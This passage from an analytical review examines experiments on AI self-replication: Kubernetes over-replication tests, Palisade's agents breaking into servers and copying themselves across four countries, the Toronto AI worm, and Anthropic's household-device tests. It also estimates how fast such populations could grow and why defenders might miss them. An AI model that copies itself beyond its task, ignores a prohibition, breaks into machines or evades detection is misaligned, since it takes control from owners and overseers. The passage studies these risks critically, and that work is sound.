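Sharing one server also weakens the requirement that the copy be separate from the original. The follow-up distinguishes separate processes, separate software environments and separate hardware. In the counted trials, the copy ran as a separate process in 2024 and in a separate software environment in 2025. In both years, unplugging the server would have stopped the original and the copy together. Only the uncounted two-computer runs put the copy on separate hardware.

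The task was also fairly easy by the standards of system administration. An experienced administrator could probably finish it in under an hour, excluding file transfer time. The agents had to work out the steps themselves, though, and in 2025 about two-thirds of the models never succeeded. *SOCK* (2025), a later benchmark, divides replication and persistence into levels, which gives more information than a single pass or fail. The ease of the task matters less as models improve, since it mainly means that stronger models should find copying routine.

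The agents earned nothing and never obtained computing power on an open market, so they did not meet METR's definition of ARA. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave ARA to later work. Palisade's experiments test one way of obtaining machines, in which agents break into the machines they copy themselves to.

### Copying without an instruction to copy

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, looked more closely at what agents do when nobody mentions replication. The researchers put 21 models in charge of an online service, counting some models twice, with reasoning mode on and off. The service ran on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines and starts or stops identical copies on request. The agents had permission to use Kubernetes, and each model was tested ten times in each of two situations.

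In the first situation, the service was overloaded and needed three copies in total to recover. A human administrator would normally add copies, so the researchers treated only copies beyond the third as a sign of risk. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, and Qwen 2.5 72B both solved the problem in every trial. Claude never went beyond three copies, but Qwen did in all ten trials, starting about 6.6 new copies per trial when two would have been enough. Llama 3.3 70B never started any, although it got further at replicating than Llama 3.1 70B in the Fudan follow-up.

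Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half the models show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, which is a generous reading of their data. In the overload test, 14 of the 21 models exceeded three copies at least once, but only seven did so in at least half their trials. Some of the excess copies resulted from confusion. In one trial, an agent scaled up the wrong service to five copies, saw no improvement and then raised the same service to ten.

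The researchers also forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini added copies in nine of ten trials without this prohibition, in two with it, and in three when the instructions also threatened to shut it down if it failed. The paper suggests that survival pressure can override a prohibition, but one extra trial is weak evidence for this. Under the prohibition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating altogether, but Claude Sonnet 4 still added copies in every trial, contrary to the paper's statement that the Claude models stopped.

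The second situation comes closer to what a rogue population would face. An automatic process kept removing copies of the agent's service, and the agent had to keep the service available. Adding copies to the same group did not help, because the process removed those too. To succeed, the agent had to set up a new group that the process was not targeting. Only two of the 15 open-weight entries did this. DeepSeek V3 succeeded in five of its ten trials, and Qwen3 32B succeeded in one trial, in one of its two modes. Five of the six closed entries succeeded at least once, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven trials. Qwen 2.5 72B, which had been very good at copying itself in the Fudan trials, kept adding copies to the targeted group and never set up a new one.

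In both situations, the agent "replicated" by sending a request to Kubernetes, which created the copy. The open-weight models' copies included the weights, while the closed models' copies were only harnesses. Ordinary access controls might have blocked many of the requests. Zhang and colleagues reply that individual developers and small teams often run agents without such controls, and they compare their simplified scenarios to crash tests. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of accidents, but the experiment is weaker evidence about escape because every copy stayed within a cluster whose owner could switch it off.

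Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had already reported the overload test using the same data, so the two publications count as one experiment. The next edition (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds the removal scenario and assesses newer models, including the open-weight Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7. It also concludes from the overload test that larger models in the same family tended to replicate more, that models that reasoned explicitly tended to show more restraint, and that ability alone did not determine how a model behaved.

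### The dispute over the "red line"

The first Fudan paper became famous as much for its title as for its results. Fudan University announces "the first self-replicating AI" on its website and quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, as saying that AI had crossed one of the few relatively clear red lines. Whether it had depends on whose definition of the red line is used.

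Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". In the Fudan trials, people approved the copying by asking for it and assisted by providing the machine. However, the statement is about what a system is able to do, and an agent that can carry out all the steps when told to could presumably do so without being told, so the paper's title is defensible on that reading.

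The claim is much harder to defend by OpenAI's threshold, which requires the model to survive profitably in the wild. That threshold is relevant because Pan and colleagues present their result as overturning OpenAI's and Google's low ratings. They shorten the threshold to "self-replication with minimal human instruction", leaving out the requirement to survive profitably.

Shanghai AI Laboratory reached the opposite conclusion in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, where red means that development or deployment should stop until the developer has reduced the risk. For self-replication, it placed most models in the green zone, certain reasoning models in the yellow and none in the red, although it had tested both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Both Shanghai groups agree that these models can start copies of themselves, but they differ on how much that matters.

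### Which steps the experiments establish

These experiments establish that open-weight models can copy themselves, which is one of the five requirements for a self-sustaining population. They also show that the models can install themselves on a new machine if it has suitable hardware and the agent already has access to it. The evidence is good despite the small samples, because the Fudan group found this in several model families and the models were weak by today's standards.

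The experiments leave the other three requirements largely unresolved. No agent had to pay for a machine or take one over. The follow-up's trials lasted two hours at most and ended when the copy answered a greeting, so they don't show whether an agent could keep a model running for months. Only the Kubernetes test provides substantial evidence about surviving removal, and most of the open-weight models of 2025 did badly on it.

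The experiments help estimate the share of installations that fail, which is only one part of k, the cost of starting a copy, in the formula for rented compute. They provide almost no information about income, rent or the rate of removal. Even the 2024 models often copied themselves successfully, and the best open-weight models have improved a great deal since. If a population launched today died out, it would more likely be because its agents could not get or keep machines than because they could not copy themselves.

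## Experiments in which a model breaks into the server it copies itself to

In the Shanghai experiments, the researchers supplied the machine that the copy ran on. Three studies from May and June 2026 tested whether agents could take over machines by breaking into them. Palisade Research and a team led from the University of Toronto also had the agents copy themselves to those machines. A Fudan University group tested only the break-in, but with 19 models and 300 servers.

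### The Palisade experiment

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put an agent and its target in separate containers on a GPU server, connected by a private network. The target ran a small web application that the researchers had written with one deliberate security flaw. Exploiting the flaw could lead the agent to a username and password for the target server. The agent worked without help after receiving a single set of instructions, which named the target and told it to break in, find the login details and copy itself there.

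The open-weight agents split the job in two to avoid running out of working memory. Once an agent controlled the target, it was supposed to start a helper agent and give it the login details. The helper then moved the weights, installed the necessary software and started the model. The closed models did everything in one session. They had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion weights.

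Palisade tracked each run through eight milestones. The agent had to find the web application, obtain the login details, log in and gain full control of the machine. It or its helper then had to find the model's files, get the weights onto the target, start the model server and receive an answer from the new model. A run counted as a success if the new model answered, whether or not it went on to attack anything.

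| Model | Access | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Share of non-refusing runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

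The best open-weight result came from the smallest model, Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one A100. Air and colleagues describe it as matching GPT-5.4, but the two models used different harnesses and did different tasks. GPT-5.4 had to install a model of about 119 gigabytes that needed two H100s, while Qwen3.6-27B only had to install its own, much smaller weights. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4.

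### What excluding refusals does to the figures

Palisade's headline success rates leave out every run in which the agent refused the task. For Qwen3.5-122B, that removes 77 of 124 runs and raises the rate from 7% to 19%.

The 7% figure is the better estimate for someone who runs the model as published. But anyone who plans to launch a self-copying agent can first train the model not to refuse, and 19% is probably closer for them. Palisade did not retrain any of the models, so neither figure measures a model modified in this way. The non-refusing runs are also not a random sample, because whether Qwen refused depended partly on how the researchers worded its instructions. The wording may also have affected how well it did the rest of the task.

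The refusal rate also varied widely between targets. When Palisade had copies of Qwen3.5-122B attack further targets, none of the 114 runs at the second target ended in refusal, but 327 of 421 at the third did.

### Where the runs failed

Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs where it did not refuse, but it produced a working copy in only nine. In 15 of the 30 runs where it took control, the agent never started the helper. Three helpers failed to find the model's files, and three more failed to move the weights. All nine helpers that moved the weights got the model running.

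If all 30 agents had started a helper and the extra helpers had done as well as the others, 18 runs would have succeeded, doubling the success rate to 38% with the same weights. Palisade did not tune its general-purpose harnesses for the task, so its rates probably understate what these models can do against such targets.

The closed models had the same difficulty until recently. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 73 of their non-refusing runs, but only eight produced a working copy. The rise to 81% with Opus 4.6 therefore came from better system administration. Air and colleagues expect open-weight models to improve in the same way. This is plausible, although Qwen3.6-27B still failed to break in during 20 of its 48 non-refusing runs.

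These results qualify the Fudan finding that copying is fairly easy for open-weight models. Fudan's agents had scripts for starting both programs. Palisade's agents had to work out the installation themselves, and most of those that controlled a server could not finish it.

### A chain across three continents

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and launched them against new targets with different flaws. Excluding refusals, the copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%) at the second target and 6 of 94 (6%) at the third. They took control of these targets more often than the original had of the first, but again failed mostly at the installation. Because the targets differed, the falling success rate does not show that copies get worse with each generation.

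The researchers then ran a chain without containers, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B its instructions once, on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the instructions and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy to the Indian machine. Each target had a different flaw. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

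The copies ran on separate hardware, unlike those in the counted Fudan trials. But the researchers had rented every machine, given each one a suitable GPU and arranged for each copy to find the next target under the same name. They describe one completed chain and give no success rate. If each step succeeds 33% of the time and the agent has one try at each, about one chain in 27 would get through three steps.

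### The Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an imitation company network for their agent to spread through. It had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, each with at least one planted security flaw. The agent ran on an open-weight model from 2025, compressed to fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The team did not retrain the model and has not disclosed which one it used.

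The worm ran for seven days at a time without human help. Over 15 runs, it took full control of an average of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4. Some lineages reached a seventh generation.

Most of these copies did not include the model. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, and a copy on any other machine consisted of only the harness, which sent its queries to a model running elsewhere. One GPU machine can run the model for several machines without one, so a population needs fewer GPU machines than it has members. But if the owners of the GPU machines regain control of them, the other copies stop working too.

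The agent also didn't have to install the model in the main runs. The team had only 30 GPUs, so all the copies used a shared pool of model servers that the researchers had set up. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the agent installed and started the model and its harness in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Most of Palisade's open-weight models had a lower success rate after breaking in, but the Toronto harness included purpose-built copying tools, which the researchers had added because the model kept making mistakes without them.

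Only 44% of attempts to take full control succeeded, mainly because the model wrote faulty attack code. Different copies made up for many of these errors by repeatedly returning to machines that earlier attempts had failed to take over. The model also attacked three machines whose flaws became public only in 2026, after its training had ended. Given public descriptions of these flaws, it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A halt to new models would therefore not limit existing ones to the flaws they learned about in training.

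Guan and colleagues describe the worm as self-sustaining, but nobody removed any copies during the experiment, so it never had to replace losses. Its rate of spread gives a rough idea of how much removal it could have withstood. The number of copies grew fairly steadily from one to about 21 in a week, so about 11 were running on average and each produced roughly 0.26 new ones a day. If defenders had removed more than about a quarter of the copies each day, the population would have shrunk.

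Even that estimate assumes a very favourable network. Every machine had an exploitable flaw and could reach every other machine, and the network had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection. However, the team deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and a criminal would probably try to add one. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* says that every online device is a potential target, which goes well beyond what a test on 33 deliberately weakened machines can show.

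### Nineteen models and three hundred servers

The Palisade and Toronto studies tested at most five open-weight models. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 open-weight and eight closed models on the break-in alone. It used 300 servers built around 30 publicly documented flaws in free software. Half the servers ran one secure service beside the vulnerable one, and half ran three. The agent received only the server's address and standard security-testing tools. It had up to 40 minutes or 40 steps to gain the ability to run commands on the server.

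Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest. Kimi K2 Thinking, the best open-weight model, broke into 53.3% of the simpler servers and 51.3% of those with extra secure services. It did slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed model released a month later. The extra services made little difference to most models.

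Each model had three tries at each server, and a server counted as broken into if any try succeeded. Kimi K2 Thinking's 53.3% success rate over three tries corresponds to between 22% and 53% per try, depending on how evenly the difficulty was spread across the servers.

Luo and colleagues found that break-in rates correlated strongly with general ability (0.89 for the simpler servers and 0.83 for the others). A model's ability to copy itself, however, is a poor guide to whether it can break into a server. Qwen 2.5 72B copied itself in nine of ten trials at Fudan in 2024 but broke into only 11% to 12% of these servers. A model from 2024 may thus be able to copy itself on a machine it is given but still have trouble breaking into another.

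The most capable open-weight models also need the rarest machines. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion weights, so a full copy needs about six 96-gigabyte cards. Qwen3 32B fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU but broke into only 29% of the simpler servers and 17% of the others. A population built on Kimi K2 Thinking would break into a larger share of its targets but have far fewer to choose from.

Better software could raise these rates without a new model. In 46% of the failures, the tools either could not identify the vulnerable program or contained no working attack for it. In another 42%, the model used the tools badly.

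Newer open-weight models would probably do better as well. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a narrowing gap between closed models and open-weight families such as GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek. In *ReproBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce known flaws from scratch, the open-weight GLM-5.2 averaged 64.6 points out of 100 and the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 50.

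### How many targets a copy must find

If each copy has Qwen3.5-122B's 19% success rate and a 10% chance of being lost each day, then by the earlier formula for stolen compute, the population grows only if each copy finds more than about 0.53 suitable targets a day (0.10 / 0.19), or roughly one every two days.

| Success rate per target | Targets needed per day at 5% daily loss | At 10% daily loss | At 50% daily loss |
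|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| 7% (Qwen3.5-122B, counting refusals) | 0.7 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 1% (invented) | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The formula uses the success rate per target, so repeated attempts help. An agent that can try each target three times, with an independent 19% chance each time, succeeds on 47% of targets and needs only 0.21 targets a day.

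Copying is fast enough that time is not the main constraint. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes per copy, so an agent could attack at least 24 servers a day if it knew of that many. If 19% of those attacks succeeded and 10% of agents were lost each day, the replacement number would be about 46. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade's simulator reaches 13,000 copies because it never runs out of targets.

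A real population would have to keep finding new targets. If 1,000 copies lost 10% of their machines each day, they would have to replace 100 machines a day. At a 19% success rate, they would need about 530 suitable targets a day, or more than 190,000 a year. Some could be machines the population had attacked before, if the owners had removed the copy without fixing the flaw.

### Why real success rates would be lower

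Palisade deliberately made its targets easy. Each had one simple flaw, and none had the firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection that many real servers have. Air and colleagues also acknowledge that real web applications rarely expose login details as these targets did, so an attacker would normally need further steps to get from the application to the machine it runs on.

Every server in all three studies also had an exploitable flaw, and in Palisade's tests each one had enough GPU memory and disk space for the model. On the internet, most servers an agent tried would fail at least one of these conditions. An agent could spend days attacking well-maintained machines without success, or break into one that had no GPU.

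On a real GPU server, the owner's work may already fill the memory. The agent would then have to stop that work to make room for itself, and the owner would probably notice.

*ReproBench* tested whether agents could reproduce known flaws on real software rather than in purpose-built tests. Of 150 pairings of a model with a flaw, only 11 came close to full marks. This is weak evidence about how often models could break into live servers, because the agents first had to get the affected device's software running themselves. Many failed at that step because the software was unavailable or hard to run on other hardware, a problem that an attacker facing a live server does not have.

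Security specialists disagreed about how urgent the findings were. In Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026), Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security start-up RunSybil, warned that organisations that patch at human speed will fall behind. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests systems by attacking them, cautioned in the same article against confusing success in a laboratory with success in operation. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals automating familiar attacks than about AI getting out of human control.

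### The missing count of reachable GPU servers

Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable. They did not test this, since they gave their agents the target's name at the start. The Toronto worm searched only a closed network full of vulnerable machines.

The most important missing measurement is how many suitable targets a copy could find in a day. None of these studies estimates that number, and it could plausibly be far below 0.53 or far above it. The experiments do give at least a rough idea of the success rate against easy targets, and experience with ordinary break-ins gives a rough idea of how long attackers keep a machine.

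According to Guan and colleagues, millions of GPUs of the two classes used in their experiments have shipped over the past four years. Many of those GPUs share a machine with others, sit inside private networks or are behind a cloud company's controls. Suppose, for illustration, that a million machines have a suitable GPU, 1% of them are reachable from the internet and 2% of those have a flaw the agents can exploit. That leaves 200 targets worldwide. If both shares are 10%, it leaves 10,000.

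Researchers could narrow this range without releasing an agent by surveying which GPU servers are reachable from the internet and how many of those run software with known, unpatched vulnerabilities. The survey would miss machines inside company networks, which an agent could reach after breaking into another system, but it would give a first estimate of how large a population running on compromised machines could become.

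### How hard the copies are to detect

An agent copying itself this way is conspicuous in some ways, since it moves a very large file, starts a new model server, puts a heavy load on the GPU and scans the network for its next target. Air and colleagues give four reasons why defenders might still miss it. The agents transferred their weights by several methods and set up each copy differently, leaving no fixed pattern to search for. Moving large models and running them on GPUs is also normal activity on the machines most useful to the agents. And new copies appeared every 30 to 60 minutes, faster than human security staff usually respond.

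Open weights make the copies somewhat harder to find. All copies of one model contain the same weights, but a search for those weights would also turn up the files that thousands of legitimate users have downloaded.

The Toronto worm was slower and easier to spot. It took about five days to reach half of its network, because the model had to reason through each attack, and it left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. Guan and colleagues note that the slow spread gives defenders more time than a conventional worm does, though they expect this advantage to shrink as models get faster.

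Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which puts the median time to detect an intrusion at 10 days. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, that is 6.7% a day, and a copy with a 19% success rate would need to find about 0.35 suitable targets daily. The 10-day median may not apply to stolen GPU servers. It includes intruders who tried to avoid notice, whereas a running model uses hardware that its owner is paying for and probably wants back. It also covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

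## Experiments with small models on cheap household devices

A population that runs on GPU servers can grow only as long as it keeps finding more of them. TV boxes, smart ovens and other cheap household devices are far more numerous, and many have poor security. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published experiments on whether agents could run and spread on such hardware. They conclude in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models (up to about 30 billion weights) may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices. They found that these models can already complete many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to combine them.

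None of the experiments had a model copy itself from one household device to another. The three main ones tested different parts of that process, with different models and machines.

| Experiment | Who or what installed the model | Model installed | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4, 26 billion weights | 15 Android TV boxes | Ran at 0.39 tokens a second |
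| Unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nine types of hardware | Worked on eight types |
| Network | GLM-5.2, from a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight cloud machines imitating Android devices | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

### Fifteen TV boxes running one model

Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and connected them on a local network. They ran a version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, across all of them. The model's 26 billion weights take up 13 gigabytes even at half a byte each, which is too much for one box's 4 gigabytes of memory.

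*Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a language model split across 15 boxes, each holding two of the model's layers of weights. Calculations pass through the layers in order, so each box did its share and sent the result to the next. One pass through all 15 boxes produced one token, a fragment of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or one every 2.6 seconds.

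The researchers split the model and installed the pieces themselves, so the experiment shows that $825 worth of TV boxes can run a fairly capable model, but not that any model could set itself up on them.

### How long a task takes at that speed

At 0.39 tokens a second, the boxes produce about 33,700 tokens a day (0.39 × 86,400 seconds). If an agent had to write 200,000 tokens to set up one new copy, including its reasoning, commands and failed attempts, the work would take about 5.9 days. The 200,000 figure is an assumption, used only to give a sense of scale. A GPU generating 50 tokens a second would finish in 67 minutes, close to the time Palisade's agents needed for each copy.

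The task may take longer than six days, because the agent also needs time to read the output of its commands. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so a real group would be spread over many homes. If the internet added 50 milliseconds to each of the 15 handovers, the speed would fall to about 0.30 tokens a second and the task would take 7.7 days. Home routers also tend to block incoming connections, which makes the boxes harder to link.

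However, an agent only has to work out how to install the model once for each kind of device. It can then save the steps as a script and run it on other devices of that kind. The script runs at normal speed because it doesn't need the model. Only a new kind of device would then take six days, and familiar ones would take little longer than the file transfer.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

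Different chips and operating systems need different software to run a model, and installation can fail in many ways, such as mismatched drivers, a package that won't install, or too little memory. A conventional worm runs a fixed program and stops on a system its author did not plan for, but an agent can read the error message and try something else.

Zhou and Freeman tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights. It had to get Llama 3.1 8B running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. 华尔街见闻 mentions a Jetson Nano (a small computer board from Nvidia), a Mac and a PC with an RTX 4090, so at least some of the nine were much more powerful than a TV box.

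Eight out of nine is a count of hardware types, so it is weak evidence of how often a single attempt works. In a related test on unfamiliar devices, the same model succeeded in only 45% of its first attempts.

Qwen3.5-9B was installing Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself, but the two models are about the same size, so installing itself would probably not be much harder. Neither model fits comfortably on one TV box, which has 4 gigabytes of memory. At half a byte per weight, Llama 3.1 8B needs all 4 gigabytes and Qwen3.5-9B needs 4.5.

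Models that fit on these devices are much weaker. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes running a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, after reading the Anthropic post. The model was given three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules and correctly converted "about a third" to 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This was one person's informal trial of an older model and did not test replication, but the error suggests that the model is far from being able to debug an installation.

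### Notes for later copies

The 45% success rate comes from an experiment on whether agents can learn from the failures of earlier ones. When Qwen3.5-9B got stuck, the harness started a new copy of the agent and gave it the previous one's notes, error logs and list of attempted solutions. Over six generations, with no change to the model's weights, the success rate rose from 45% in the first to between 61% and 84% in the later ones.

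Notes are important for a population limited to already-released models because they are an easy way to stop agents from repeating a failed approach. In the formula for stolen compute, raising the success rate of an installation from 45% to 84% has almost the same effect as nearly doubling the number of suitable targets.

The researchers also tried letting Qwen3.5-9B ask Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger closed model, for advice. According to 华尔街见闻, this did not help because the small model could not work out what to ask. Notes may work better because the new agent receives them without having to ask.

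How much a real population would benefit from such notes depends on how similar its devices are. Notes about one TV box should help a lot with another of the same make but hardly at all with a smart oven. Wrong notes would spread the same way as right ones. Anyone who captured a copy could also read its notes and learn what the population had tried.

### A worm directed from a separate server

The network experiment came closest to replication. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, cut them off from the internet and planted a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy its files to them, get a model running on each and continue spreading from there.

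GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test that completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four trials and seven in the fifth, or 34 of 35 possible installations if the starting machine counts as one of the eight. That is very reliable, but the machines all ran the same imitation of Android, so an agent that had solved the installation once could largely repeat it. With only five trials, the confidence interval for the rate of complete success is wide, from 28% to 99.5%.

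However, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. It installed Llama 3.1 8B on them instead. If someone had unplugged the server, eight machines would have been left running a model that had done none of the work. Llama 3.1 8B probably could not have carried on, since the smallest model that copied itself in the Fudan follow-up had 14 billion weights and was given scripts and login details.

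These copies, like most in the Toronto experiment of Guan and colleagues, would stop spreading as soon as someone switched off the machine running the directing model. This weakens the claim that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut down. The claim would hold only if the model on the devices could spread copies itself.

GLM-5.2 is already public, and its licence allows anyone to use it commercially. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it ranked first among open models and third among all available models on a combined index of benchmarks. Its developer, Z.AI, trained it specifically on long-running agentic tasks, which may be why it could combine the steps when the smaller models could not.

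### The projection for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman extrapolated the past rate of improvement in small open-weight models. They roughly estimate that, if this rate continues, a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They write that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after".

Extending a trend by a few months is fairly safe, but steady progress in general ability may not bring steady progress at this task. The small models failed mainly at combining steps, and small changes in the reliability of each step have a large effect on the success rate of a long chain. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes all 20 in 12% of attempts, and at 97% per step it completes them in 54%. A modest improvement could therefore take a model from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, either earlier or later than the trend implies. Notes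 or a better harness could also make this happen sooner without a new model.

Qwen3.6-27B, a small model, completed a similar chain on better hardware in Air and colleagues' GPU-server experiment, where it had one target at a time. Working across many machines and unusual hardware therefore seems to limit small models more than copying does.

Even if the projection is right, a model with 30 billion weights would not fit on a TV box. Like Gemma 4, it would need a group of boxes, and it might run more slowly than Gemma 4 did. The version of Gemma in the TV-box experiment uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion weights for each token. A model that uses all 27 billion of its weights needs about seven times as much calculation. If calculation accounts for most of the delay, such a model would write about 0.06 tokens a second on the same boxes, and the 200,000-token task would take 40 days. Gaming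 PCs would be far better hosts, though there are fewer of them and their owners are more likely to notice.

The end of 2026 is only weeks away. Repeating the eight-machine test with the small models released since October would be a cheap, direct check on the projection.

### Whether the experiments support the headline

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his reasons: the researchers' own testing software launched the agents, the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. Kurtzer concluded that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. The AI researcher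 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register raised similar objections.

Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that leaving out the login makes their result an upper bound on real-world success, and they write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Removing the break-in was a reasonable way to study the installation, but it means that the four successes in five trials cannot be used to estimate how often a real worm would succeed. Other studies have measured break-ins, though on web servers, not TV boxes.

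The missing login may also be closer to reality here than it would be for a company's servers, because criminals have already taken over huge numbers of cheap TV boxes with ordinary malware. An agent getting in is therefore more plausible, but many of the boxes that are easiest to break into are probably already infected.

The objection about instructions is weaker, as it was for the Fudan trials, because whoever launches a worm can tell it to spread. "No agency" also seems too strong, since GLM-5.2 had to find the machines and get the installation working on them.

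Kurtzer is right that the experiments did not show self-replication. The model that ran on real household devices did not install itself, and a different model spread through the network without running on the devices. Nobody has yet combined these parts, and the combination could fail in ways that none of the parts did. The title says that models "may be capable" of replicating without a data centre, which most readers would take to mean now. The text claims only that small models may be months away from doing so, and the experiments give that some support.

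Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more favourable, calling the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. That seems fair, since the experiments show what is still missing, namely a model that can do what GLM-5.2 did and is small enough to run on the machines it takes over.

### What so slow a population could do

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in number every few days. If each copy made one more every 5.9 days and none were lost, a single copy would become 133,000 in about 101 days. That is roughly how many copies would fit on Kimwolf, the largest botnet (network of hijacked devices) they considered. Kimwolf, which did not use AI, infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers. The estimate of 133,000 assumes one copy for every 15 devices, but many routers have too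 little memory to take part.

Even a population of that size would have little computing power. 华尔街见闻 gives its combined output as 80,000 tokens a second, equal to about 40 H100s. At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 copies would produce only about 52,000. Running several agents through the same boxes might make up the difference, since each box is idle while the others do their part. Forty H100s rented for about $2,600 a day in October 2026, so a criminal with money would have little reason to hijack two million devices just to run a model.

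Selling the model's output would not bring in much either. One group of 15 boxes generates 33,700 tokens a day, and Z.AI charges about 15 cents for that many tokens from GLM-5.2, a much better model. But a population running on stolen boxes pays no rent. It could also use the boxes as criminals use botnets today, to flood websites with traffic or to disguise where other people's connections come from, and neither use requires a fast model.

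The slowness would be a serious handicap whenever someone was actively defending against the agent. A short plan and command of 100 tokens takes more than four minutes to write, and an administrator could do a lot in that time. The slowness would matter less in the search for new ways to spread. Thousands of copies could each spend a week on a different device, and any copy that found a working method could send the script to all the others. Conventional botnets rely on a human programmer to find new methods.

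Splitting the model over many boxes also makes each copy fragile, because a group of 15 boxes without spares stops working if it loses one. 华尔街见闻 suggests that unplugging a box would barely affect the network, which may be true of two million devices as a whole. If each box has a 1% chance per day of dropping out for good, a group gets through a 5.9-day task only 41% of the time and produces an average of about 0.7 new groups before it breaks up, so the population dies out. If the daily chance is 0.5%, the group produces about 1.8 and the population grows. A few spare boxes in each group would help a great deal, but the agents would have to manage them.

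Owners would probably do little to raise these rates, because few people check what their TV box is doing and the manufacturers of the cheapest ones rarely issue updates. 华尔街见闻 lists two other defences. One is stricter security standards for new devices, such as Britain's ban on weak default passwords, but these don't protect the boxes already in people's homes. The other is for internet providers to look for devices that suddenly move several gigabytes of data. A TV box downloading that much looks much like one streaming a film, so this would work better against copies that send the weights to each other. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could instead download its weights from a public site, whose operators might notice.

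## Tests of getting accounts, renting compute and staying online

An agent that cannot take over enough machines has to rent them, which means opening an account, paying the bill and giving the company no reason to close the account. None of the copying experiments tested this. The broadest attempt to measure it is *RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It divides replication into skills and tests each one separately.

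### What RepliBench covers

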